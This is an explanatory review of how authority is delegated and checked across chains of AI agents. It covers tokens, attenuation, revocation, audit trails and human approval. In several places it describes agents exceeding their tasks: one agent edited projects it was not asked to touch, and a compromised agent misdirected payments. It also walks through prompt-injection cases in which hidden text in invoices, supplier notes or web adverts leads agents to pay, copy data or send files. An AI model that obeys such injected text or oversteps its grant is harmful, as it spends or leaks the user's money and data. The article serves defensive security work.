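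The case for starting with existing standards is strong for agents inside one company, which can register each program and refuse those it does not recognise. It is weaker for agents that have had no previous contact. Booth and colleagues excluded external agents from untrusted sources from their initial project, so it would not cover the purchasing agent's first contact with a new supplier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper from October 2025, similarly described resources already available for securing today's agents but treated the identity of highly autonomous agents as a long-term problem.

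Consumers' agents are also hard to identify. A shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a login. The FIDO Alliance, a standards group best known for passkeys, is looking for ways to issue credentials to agents and tie them to their users, but Fisher and Galluzzo described this work as at an early stage. They expected people to keep sharing logins unless the secure method is also easy.

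### Known agents, unknown behaviour

Even if the purchasing agent is certain it has reached the supplier's real agent, that agent may lie about its stock, or a malicious email may have manipulated it. Knowing the other agent's identity is often most useful after something has gone wrong, because the company then knows which contract applies, whom to complain to and which agent to block.

Shutting out an agent may not achieve much, because its operator can start another in seconds with a new name and key, or run a thousand that look like unrelated customers. A good reputation therefore means little if an agent can easily abandon a bad one. Tying each agent to a registered company or a verified person makes it harder to start over, but it also reveals who is behind the agent to everyone it deals with.

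*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft internet standard, identified two privacy problems with Agent Cards. A card exposes all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks it up, and an agent that presents the same card everywhere is easy to track. If someone's personal agent contacted a clinic, a lender and a divorce lawyer in one week, anyone who could link the three visits would learn a lot about its owner. The draft proposed letting an agent reveal only some of the details on its card. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* noted that a card may also contain information a company wants to protect, such as the address of an internal agent. A2A already allows an agent to keep a fuller version of its card for authenticated callers.

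A registry, or searchable list of agents and their operators, could make impostors easier to spot. But whoever ran it might see which companies were looking for which suppliers, and could refuse to list a competitor. An intruder who broke into the registry might be able to redirect traffic meant for every agent on it. Multiple registries would spread these risks, though the purchasing agent would then need to know which to trust.

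A2A has no standard registry, and Ghumare noted that companies with many agents therefore have to build or buy an index. The OpenID Foundation expected large organisations to set their own rules about whom to trust and smaller ones to rely on outside services. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said the US government did not yet have a unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies.

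## How does permission pass from a person through a chain of agents?

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to buy replacement pumps. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent one credential that can open invoices, place orders and make payments, and let it share that credential with any agent that helps. The reading sub-agent can then make payments, although it only needs to read a document.

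Credentials like this are usually bearer tokens, which, like API keys, work for anyone who presents them. A thief who copies one from a log or a compromised sub-agent can do everything it allows. And as with a shared login, the records will not show which agent acted.

Text hidden in an invoice can pass from agent to agent until it reaches one that can pay, so an attacker doesn't need to steal a credential. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) traced the failure in one such example to the hand-over between agents. The first agent had permission only to read, but it did not pass that limit on to a finance sub-agent that had a valid credential for payments.

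This is an instance of the confused deputy problem, which Hardy described in 1988. Surapani and colleagues argued that it is harder to handle in agents, partly because a model's decision depends on wording and chance, while an ordinary program follows a fixed procedure. The permissions are also spread over people, agents and services.

The usual remedy is to issue a separate, narrow credential for each job. If the company's software attaches a read-only credential to the job of reading an invoice, any payment request during that job fails, regardless of why the model made it. Credentials are hard to keep narrow along a delegation chain, the sequence of hand-overs from a person to an agent and then to other agents.

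### Turning a request into a grant

The chain starts with what the person allows. An instruction like "Buy the pumps we need" states a goal, and no enforcement point can check an action against it. Surapani and colleagues call for an explicit list of the permitted operations, what they apply to, the recipients, the time allowed and how many more times the permission can be handed over. For example, the employee might let the purchasing agent order pumps from three approved suppliers and pay them up to $40,000 in total, until 10:00, with at most two more hand-overs.

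Most online services would have trouble expressing this. They use OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one app access to their data in another. OAuth permissions are typically short labels such as "files.read", which don't specify which files can be read, for what purpose or how many times. The Rich Authorization Requests extension adds structured details such as an amount, but someone still has to work out what those details should be.

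*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) sets out best practices for using existing standards with agents. It was written by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted the draft. The draft does not cover how to translate a task into a set of permissions. It does rule out treating a click on "OK" in the agent's own window as authorisation, and requires the server that issues tokens to obtain and record the approval itself.

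### A new token at each hand-over

When the purchasing agent needs the finance agent to pay a supplier, it should not pass on its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to get a new one. The purchasing agent's software sends its token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. In the same request, the software can identify the finance agent, name the service that will receive the new token and list the permissions it should carry. The server checks the request against the company's policy, then issues a token or refuses.

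The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, the finance agent becomes indistinguishable from the employee, as if it had borrowed the employee's login. With delegation, the token names both the employee and the finance agent acting for them. Each further exchange can nest the earlier agents inside the record, so a payment sub-agent's token might list the sub-agent, then the finance agent, then the purchasing agent.

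Token exchange provides limited protection. The standard allows the server to issue a narrower token but does not require it. The token's list of earlier agents is only informational, and a service that receives the token must not use that list to decide on access. Even if the company has just discovered that the purchasing agent is compromised, the standard does not let the payment service refuse a payment merely because that agent appears earlier in the chain.

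### Permissions that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that a hand-over may narrow permissions but never widen them. Let cap₁ be the set of actions that the purchasing agent's token allows, and cap₂ the set that the finance agent's token allows. The rule is:

cap₂ ⊆ cap₁

Every action in cap₂ must also be in cap₁. If the finance agent then passes on cap₃, the rule requires cap₃ ⊆ cap₂, so cap₃ ⊆ cap₁. However long the chain gets, the last agent can do only what the employee allowed at the start.

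*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that permissions can only shrink from one agent to the next, and adds that obligations, such as getting a manager's approval above a certain sum, can only grow. The proof requires the token to carry the actual limits, not just a label, and the enforcement point to be able to evaluate them. The paper also cites a separate test of narrowing on A2A, which covered 5,400 generated chains and took about 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over.

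Software needs an exact test to check that one grant is narrower than another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) compares five things: the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and the number of further hand-overs allowed. With each hand-over, the first four may not widen and the number of further hand-overs must fall. In its example, an agent may summarise a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to internal systems. The agent can pass a formatting agent the right to prepare the summary for the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software refuses before the formatting agent receives anything.

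The basic rule stops an agent from passing on more permissions than it has, but does not require it to pass on fewer. A purchasing agent that gave every helper all of its own permissions would comply. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), software outside the agents works out what to pass on. It grants only the permissions that the delegating agent has and the receiving agent's role includes. If the purchasing agent can read, order and pay, and the reading role covers reading and summarising, the reading sub-agent gets only permission to read. The design also sets limits on things like irreversible actions and computing cost, and these limits can only fall along the chain.

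These designs rely on a server or other trusted software to apply the rule. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it into the token, so that a holder can narrow a token without asking anyone. The service that will receive the token starts with a secret key, K, and an identifier. Each restriction then gets a code, which the software computes using the previous code as the key:

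code₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

code₁ = HMAC(code₀, "pay supplier 0417 only")

code₂ = HMAC(code₁, "at most $12,000")

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key and a message into a short code, and there is no practical way to recover the key from the code. The token contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest code. An agent that holds code₂ can add a restriction by computing code₃, but it cannot remove the $12,000 limit because it cannot recover code₁. The payment service has K, so it can recompute the series and check that the last code matches.

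The main drawback of an ordinary macaroon is that only a service that knows K can check it. Birgisson and colleagues outlined a public-key version that avoids this. Biscuit, a newer token, also lets holders add restrictions but not remove them. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its restrictions.

### Binding a token to its holder

A company can make stolen tokens much less useful by tying each one to a private key that only the right agent has. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specified one way to do it:

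1. The finance agent's software creates a pair of keys, and proves that it has the private one when it asks for a token.
2. The authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. For every request, the finance agent's software signs a fresh proof. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The payment service checks the signature, and checks that the key in the proof is the one to which the server tied the token.

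Someone who steals only the token cannot produce the proof. Mutual TLS gives much the same protection. When a connection opens, the two programs exchange certificates, such as those SPIFFE provides, and the server can tie a token to the agent's certificate. But many companies route traffic through gateways that end one encrypted connection and start another, and Kasselman and colleagues note that the proof of identity does not carry over to the new connection. DPoP proofs travel with the request, so they can pass through the gateways.

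A DPoP proof does not cover the contents of a request, including the amount of a payment, and relies on the encrypted connection to keep them intact. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass between several programs inside one service. These tokens can be tied to a particular sum, so that an intruder who finds one in a log cannot reuse it for a larger payment.

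Neither method helps if the attacker works through the agent. When a doctored invoice misleads the finance agent's model, the request goes out through the agent's own software, which signs it as usual. Kasselman and colleagues do insist that the model must never have access to credentials, since a prompt injection could cause it to reveal them. The surrounding software should hold the keys and attach the token.

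### Expiry and cancellation

A token that expires in minutes gives a thief little time to use it and limits the harm if the company forgets to cancel it. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, recommends that agents' tokens last 15 minutes and allows an hour at most. The token exchange standard includes an example token that lasts one minute.

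An expiry time is a crude limit on a token because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the token may still work after the task is complete or expire halfway through. They suggest also limiting the number of uses and checking again at certain stages. But if the checks come too often, people tire of them and choose "remember my approval", which brings back the broad permission.

Sometimes the company needs to cancel a token before it expires. Cancelling the purchasing agent's token should also cancel every token derived from it, but token exchange does not do this automatically. The standard creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the finance agent's token may keep working. The company has to track which tokens came from which and notify every enforcement point when one is cancelled.

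In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the software traces a token back to the original grant every time an agent presents it. At each hand-over, it checks the signature, how the permission was narrowed and whether anyone has cancelled it. It never relies on an earlier result. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes keeping permissions as live entries in a shared database, so that changing one entry affects every later decision. Both approaches allow quick cancellation, but the agents cannot work if the system that holds the current state goes down. Macaroons let agents pass on narrower tokens without contacting a server, but this makes it harder to find and cancel all of those tokens later.

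### A record that holds up

After a bad payment, investigators need to know who passed what to whom, but the list of agents inside an exchanged token may be wrong. Sweeney describes a weakness that was disclosed to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain could mix tokens from two different jobs, and the server would then sign a record of a chain that never existed.

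To solve this, Sweeney proposes that the server sign a receipt for each hand-over, naming both agents, both tokens and the permissions passed on. Investigators can follow the receipts back to the person's original consent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with several formats that differ in how much of the chain they reveal to each recipient. For instance, a supplier might need proof that somebody authorised an order, but not details of how the buying company arranges its agents.

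Kasselman and colleagues also want logs to record any later cancellation and its cause, and to show whether anyone has tampered with them.

### Three hand-overs in the purchasing example

The enforcement point has to make the final decision without relying on the model. Training a model to refuse unauthorised requests reduces the number that reach the enforcement point, but as Surapani and colleagues note, it leaves no record of a decision.

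Here is how the pump order might go. The employee's grant is the one described earlier, and the payment sub-agent is a small agent that the finance agent uses to deal with the bank.

| Time and hand-over | What the new token allows | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00, employee to purchasing agent | Order pumps from three approved suppliers and pay them | $40,000 in total | 10:00 |
| 9:20, purchasing agent to finance agent | Pay one of those suppliers for one order | $12,000 | 9:35 |
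| 9:22, finance agent to payment sub-agent | Make one payment to the account on file for that supplier | $11,800 | 9:27 |

At 9:23 the payment sub-agent asks to pay $11,800. The enforcement point checks the token, the sub-agent's proof that it holds the right key, the time, the account and the amount. It confirms that nobody has cancelled any of the three permissions, allows the payment and marks the token as used.

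Suppose an attacker takes control of the payment sub-agent at 9:22. Any request to pay $30,000, to pay a new account, or to pay at 9:28 will fail, and the authorisation server will not issue the sub-agent a token for more than $11,800. If the employee cancels the order at 9:24, before any payment, an enforcement point that checks for cancellations will refuse payments from then on, but one that checks only expiry times will still allow them until 9:27. If the payment was made at 9:23, cancelling the token will not reverse it.

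Attenuation alone does not protect the $40,000 total. The purchasing agent could issue four tokens for $12,000 each. Each fits within the employee's grant, but together they allow $48,000 in payments. To prevent this, something has to keep a running total. In *Provable Authority* (2026), the system sets aside the money before it issues a single-use credential for the payment. After three tokens for $12,000, only $4,000 would remain, and the system would refuse the fourth. It has to check the balance and set aside the money in a single step, or two agents that ask at the same moment might both get the last $12,000.

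Passing permission along is harder when the chain leaves the company, because the supplier has its own authorisation server, which will not normally accept the buyer's tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method in which an agent exchanges its token for a signed statement, then presents the statement to the other company's server to get a token there. According to Sweeney, this method carries the identities of the person and agents across the boundary but does not limit what each agent may do on the other side.

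### What agent frameworks provide by default

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether popular tools for building agents supply these protections. It assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. By the paper's standard, a good system still keeps the agent within the permissions it was given, makes a stolen token useless elsewhere, and leaves a record that links each action to a chain of hand-overs.

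They considered four adversaries:

- **Confused deputy.** Someone manipulates an agent into using its legitimate permissions for the attacker's purposes.
- **Token theft and replay.** Someone copies a token and uses it from another place.
- **Privilege escalation.** Hostile text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not require.
- **Compromised sub-agent.** Someone takes over a sub-agent that has more permissions than its task needs.

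They derived eight requirements from these. The table gives their reading of which existing standards can fully meet each requirement, and how far MCP's own authorisation rules meet it by default.

| Requirement | Standards that can fully supply it | MCP by default |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |
| Each hand-over can only narrow permissions | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
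| Each token works only for its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | OAuth, OpenID Connect, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE | Partly |
| Cancellation reaches the enforcement points promptly | None | Partly |
| A tamper-evident record covers every privileged action | None | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |

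The two rows marked "None" are cancellation along a chain and a complete record. Dantuluri and Sundi examined nine standards and judged that none fully provides either. A company that adopted all nine would still have to build these parts itself.

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are widely used frameworks for building agents. Dantuluri and Sundi found that none of them meets any of the eight requirements by default, and that all four adversaries would succeed against each. MCP did somewhat better, mainly because it restricts each token to a particular server, which partly protects against theft. The other three adversaries would still succeed.

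The evidence behind these verdicts varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only one framework, LangGraph, and replaced the model with a script that made the tool calls, to test the permission checks rather than the model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they read the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 specification. Their reading of MCP is not quite consistent. In a comparison of standards elsewhere in the paper, they give MCP no credit for changing keys or for cancellation, but partial credit for record-keeping. They report in both places that MCP has no rule on narrowing, so that finding is firmer.

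The main finding about the frameworks is believable. In an independent audit that Dantuluri and Sundi cite, Mellafe Zuvic also found that LangGraph does not check each tool call against a user's permissions by default. But the finding applies only to the frameworks' default behavior. None of the three is presented as a permission system, and a careful developer can put one in front of the tools. The study did not measure how many developers do.

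Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, which found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### The broker, and what its results prove

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and their tools. At each hand-over, it issues a new short-lived token that is tied to the sub-agent's identity and narrowed to its task. Every tool call has to pass through the broker, which allows or refuses the call without consulting a model and logs the chain.

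The broker stopped all four adversaries, as well as 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a cancelled one. It also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A simulation of 2,000 hand-overs, in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions, measured everything a compromised sub-agent could read, change or trigger. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with one shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and each new token took about 5.4.

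These figures are weak evidence. The broker allows exactly what the sub-agent's token lists, so the average reach of 1.5 mostly reflects how small Dantuluri and Sundi made the tasks. If they had given each sub-agent 300 permissions, its reach would have been 300. They say themselves that the size of the reduction is not the main point. The more important change is that reach now depends on the task and no longer grows with the company's systems. That is a real advantage, but it follows from the design and didn't need 2,000 simulations to establish it. The 200,000 forgeries add little, because a random guess at a code of this kind has almost no chance of success. The test could have revealed only a gross programming error.

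The study does not address the harder question of how narrowly people can define real tasks. It involved no live model, no real company and no user who had forgotten to grant a permission that the job turned out to need. Agents will keep failing if the limits are too tight, and someone will probably loosen them.

Dantuluri and Sundi also have a commercial interest, because both work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. The paper describes that product at some length. They have not released the broker's code, so others cannot repeat the tests. They also built the insecure system they compared the broker with, though the framework findings suggest that system was not unrealistic.

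The broker depends on knowing which agent is which. In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's own tests, the theft succeeded when the attacker could present the victim's identity as well as the stolen token. They explicitly assume that identity is sound, but this may not hold on a compromised machine.

The most serious limitation is that the broker stops a confused deputy only when the attacker wants something outside the token's limits. Under Dantuluri and Sundi's definition, a confused deputy has permission for what it does. If a doctored invoice makes the finance agent pay an approved supplier $11,800 for pumps that cost $9,000, the payment passes every check.

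The timing figures are more reassuring. Even the 0.22 milliseconds per hand-over in the A2A test is far less than the time a model takes to respond, which is typically at least several hundred milliseconds. The main burden is running the servers, registering the agents and writing the rules.

No finished standard combines the existing standards for hand-overs between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi also argued that nobody had yet combined them, but Sweeney's proposal had combined token exchange, DPoP and enforced narrowing a month earlier. In the same month, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) proposed another combination that covers chains of several agents. Sweeney counted several dozen drafts on some part of the problem. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed a number of such designs, described narrowing at each hand-over as an intuition that a few early sources share, not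 a settled consensus.

### Where the limits come from

The broker starts from limits that somebody has already written. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) covers in more detail how people might write them. It is a proposal with no experiments, published in January 2025, before most of the work described here.

South and colleagues proposed three tokens. One identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. Another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which links the other two and can include limits and an expiry time. A shop or bank that receives all three can check that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. The researchers thought this would also help in legal disputes, because the other party would no longer have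 to judge from appearances whether the agent had authority.

South and colleagues wanted people to write the limits in ordinary language, but did not want software to enforce that wording directly, since a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things to different readers. They also preferred rules about resources, such as files and databases, to rules about tasks, because resources are easier to list. In their example, a user writes that an agent may work on the files for one project but may not open financial folders. A language model turns this into exact rules about named folders, and ordinary software enforces the rules once the user has checked and approved them.

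The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its approach. The model may translate the user's request into the wrong rules, and the user may not notice, especially if the rules are long. A prompt injection could influence the translation. People who get too many requests for approval start to accept them without reading them. The company that runs the login service could also track which services a person's agents use.

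The paper discusses hand-overs between agents only briefly. In its example, a project-management agent called Alice asks an accounting agent called Bob for financial data and describes in ordinary language what the user has allowed. Bob replies with an exact version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, which either the user or Alice approves. This fails Dantuluri and Sundi's test, because Alice's approval is worthless if an attacker controls its model. In their broker and in Sweeney's proposal, a server compares the two sets of permissions without relying on any agent's judgment. *InterSAGE* (2026), which presents a competing design, makes a related criticism that proposals extending OAuth, including South and colleagues' own, do not enforce the narrowing of permissions all the way along a chain.

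The two approaches work fairly well together. A company could have a model draft the limits, a person approve them, and a server make sure that no later hand-over exceeds them. For the pump order, the employee would check three supplier names, one sum and a deadline, which most people could do properly. It would be much harder to check the limits for an agent that manages all of a company's purchasing for a year.

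South and colleagues also warned that when the limits apply to another party's agent or system, that party may have to enforce them. The company in the example can give the supplier's agent a token that opens one order record for 15 minutes, and the company's own enforcement point will refuse everything else. But once the supplier's agent has read the record, no token controls what the supplier does with it.

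## What can permission checks not settle?

A permission check cannot show whether the person who approved an agent's limits wants a particular action now. A purchasing agent might pay the wrong party even though the recipient is approved, the amount is within the agent's limit, and the token is valid.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActWithin*, calculated how much money can go to the wrong recipients this way. In their example, an agent must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an alternative recipient for each payment and allows at most one switch. The company then decides to switch the 12-unit payment, but the software that settles payments cannot confirm this decision before the money is due. An attacker who controls the agent can send the 12 units to the old recipient and switch one of the 4-unit payments instead. As a result, 16 of the 24 units go to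 the wrong recipients, although the payer approved every recipient and amount and the agent made only one switch.

Limiting the amount switched to 12 units, instead of limiting the number of switches, would have been a worse rule because all 24 units could have been misdirected. But no rule can get the loss below 16 without also blocking a legitimate plan, because the attacker's payments are exactly those the company would have wanted if it had switched that 4-unit payment. The software needs better information to avoid this loss, which falls to zero if a trusted system can confirm the current plan in time.

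Permitted steps can also combine to do something the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. It is allowed to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing about the request looks wrong.

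Even without an attacker, an agent can make unwanted changes that its permissions allow. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent changed other projects too.

### Permissions stay fixed while trust changes

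*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that most access control was designed for software that behaves predictably. An agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or search for password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. If it reads a malicious web page, it deserves less trust, but its permissions stay the same.

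They also argue that nobody can solve this by verifying agents in advance. Their proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. For any program, someone could build an agent that runs it and deletes the computer's files if and only if the program stops. A perfect checker would label this agent unsafe exactly when the program stops, which would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs.

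The theorem rules out only a checker that is always right, before the agent runs, about every possible agent and every input. Someone could still prove that one particular agent is safe, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem applies just as much to ordinary programs, which companies have run under permission checks for decades. It also assumes unlimited time and memory, so strictly speaking it does not cover an agent that the company always stops after an hour, though testing every input that agent might receive would still be hopeless.

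More importantly, an enforcement point can refuse to let the agent in the proof delete the files when it tries, without having to predict that it will. Shi and colleagues reply that a harmless-looking step may prepare the way for a harmful one, and that foreseeing this would mean predicting the agent's whole run. But software can keep a record of earlier steps instead. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor in which every file inherits the history of whatever the agent read to write it. When the agent tries to send the file of invoice rows, the monitor can therefore compare the file's history with the user's instruction to send only totals. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the rate of harmful actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5% for one agent.

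The monitor still works only if somebody has stated the restriction. If the user had only asked the agent to "send the auditor what she needs", the monitor would have had no exact rule to check.

### Weighing trust against risk

Shi and colleagues propose to decide on each action by a ratio:

safety margin = trust ÷ risk

Trust is the product of several scores, including how reliable the information's source is, how certain the model is, and how trustworthy the tool is. Risk is the highest of three scores: how confidential the data is, how hard the action would be to undo, and how far the damage could spread. The system allows the action if the ratio of trust to risk is high, asks the user if it is middling, and blocks the action if it is low.

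In one example from Shi and colleagues, hidden text in a web advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. They give the information a trust score of 0.09, the plan 0.3 and the transfer a risk of 1.0, so the ratio is 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5. The result is sensible, but they chose the scores, so the example illustrates the formula without testing it. They also have the system ask the user to confirm the transfer, although under their own rule it should block a transfer with such a low ratio.

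The formula can also block legitimate payments. None of the trust scores in the examples is above 1, so an action with a risk of 1.0 cannot get a ratio above 1, even if the user requested it. Any doubt lowers the ratio below 1, and the paper gives a ratio below 1 as an example of when to block. Other thresholds might work better, but Shi and colleagues give no method for setting them. They present the framework as a way to organise existing research, and it is more convincing as that than as a rule for approving payments.

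### The lost deposit

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, focus more on what happens to the user. In their example, someone asks a personal assistant agent to secure a rental flat. The agent may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit and send only the documents the application requires. It pays the deposit, which takes the flat off the market, and then discusses the documents with the letting agency's agent. Because of an outdated permission or a malicious prompt, the agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor detects the excessive request and stops everything. The application is now incomplete, so the user loses the deposit and gets a generic error message.

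Bhatia and Neuman take four positions:

- Software can only estimate what a user intends.
- A trust score loses its meaning when it passes to another company.
- A correct refusal can leave the user worse off.
- Easy recovery may tempt developers to weaken their first checks.

The paper gives arguments for all four claims but reports no experiments. Bhatia and Neuman call the claim about recovery a hypothesis that nobody has measured.

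Bhatia and Neuman distinguish between following rules and doing what the user wanted. Software can predict whether a payment will stay within budget and confirm afterwards that it did, but it cannot confirm that the user wanted the payment, because it has no access to the user's mind. Feedback helps only a little, since people often put up with results they did not want. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report whether an action passed or failed the rules, and to give a separate estimate, clearly marked as uncertain, of whether it matches the user's intent. They argue that intent has no formal definition, so there is nothing definite to verify. This argument does not rely on Rice's theorem, unlike that of Shi and colleagues.

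I think this is right about vague wishes but goes too far for plain mistakes.

 

If the agent orders pumps that do not fit, the employee can say so and nobody will doubt it. With enough such cases, a company could test whether its estimates are accurate. The argument is stronger when the user never had a definite preference, for example about how much extra to pay for delivery a day earlier.

### What Verifiable Intent verifies

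Bhatia and Neuman's main example of a misleading label is Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard developed with Google for purchases by agents. Fourez (2026) presented it in the March announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, as a way for people to know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked.

Mastercard's draft specification *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a chain of signed statements, each naming the key that must sign the next. A credential provider first vouches for the user's key for about a year. If the user is present, they sign the final basket and price, and the agent only forwards the signed statement. Otherwise, the user signs a statement that sets limits, names the agent's key, and lasts between one and 30 days. In one example, the user asks for a tennis racket and some balls from a particular shop for under $300. Once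 the agent has chosen the items, it signs one statement for the payment network and another for the shop. Each recipient sees only the details it needs, and matching references in the two statements prevent anyone from attaching the payment to a different basket.

Software can then check the amount, the payee and the shop. The product's name, brand, colour and size are only descriptive, and the specification does not enforce them. An agent that bought a child's racket for $40 from the right shop could therefore pass those checks, even though Fourez gave buying an item "in the right size" as an example of what people might ask of an agent. The signed record could still help in a dispute by showing what the user authorised, though the specification leaves it to others to resolve disputes.

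Bhatia and Neuman consider the cryptography sound but object to the name Verifiable Intent, which might lead auditors or customers to think the standard solves the problem of intent. The complaint is fair, because "verifiable limits" would describe the standard better. The limits also cover only the transaction itself. A proposal submitted to the IETF would add conditions about the circumstances, such as whether a venue is open or an account has money in it. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will develop Verifiable Intent further, together with Google's protocol for agent payments.

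### Trust scores between companies

Suppose the purchasing agent sends the supplier's agent an order with a note giving a 92% probability that it is what the employee wants. The supplier's agent has not received the employee's messages or an explanation of how the purchasing agent arrived at the number. It could accept the number without checking it, or try to estimate its own without the employee's request. The purchasing agent could also send the evidence, but that would give the supplier the company's internal conversations.

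Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score sent without its evidence is worse than no score if the recipient relies on it, because a recipient with no score has to judge for itself. They suggest either sending a cryptographic summary of the evidence or dropping the score, but they do not know whether a summary can be useful without revealing too much. Their stronger claim, that trust may be impossible in principle to transfer between companies without the underlying data, is a conjecture. Limits such as a maximum price can still be transferred, since any enforcement point can check them.

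Credit scores are a reason to doubt the conjecture. Lenders use the scores without seeing all the records behind them, because they can check past scores against who repaid. Two companies that traded often might build a similar record of how often an agent's confident orders turned out to be mistakes. No such record would exist when the purchasing agent first contacted a new supplier.

### Asking a person

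In the rental example, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to ask the user before it stops. The user could negotiate with the agency, give up the deposit, or decide the flat is worth the loss of privacy. This seems better than an error message, but the user may be asleep when the question arrives. Asking the user also gives a dishonest agency some leverage, since a user who has already paid is under pressure to hand over the documents.

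Permission checks are also weakened by approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. In a more direct test, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one of the requests each tester saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated check. The testers were also not risking their own work, so people may refuse more often in real life. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for commands meant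 to be obviously dangerous.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of people who work with agents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because users may just be tired or facing a deadline. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of those 105, users had switched to approving everything automatically.

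Letting people set rules in advance did not work in the one experiment here that tried it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on every action one by one. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then they mostly said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group.

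Better questions help more. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
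| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

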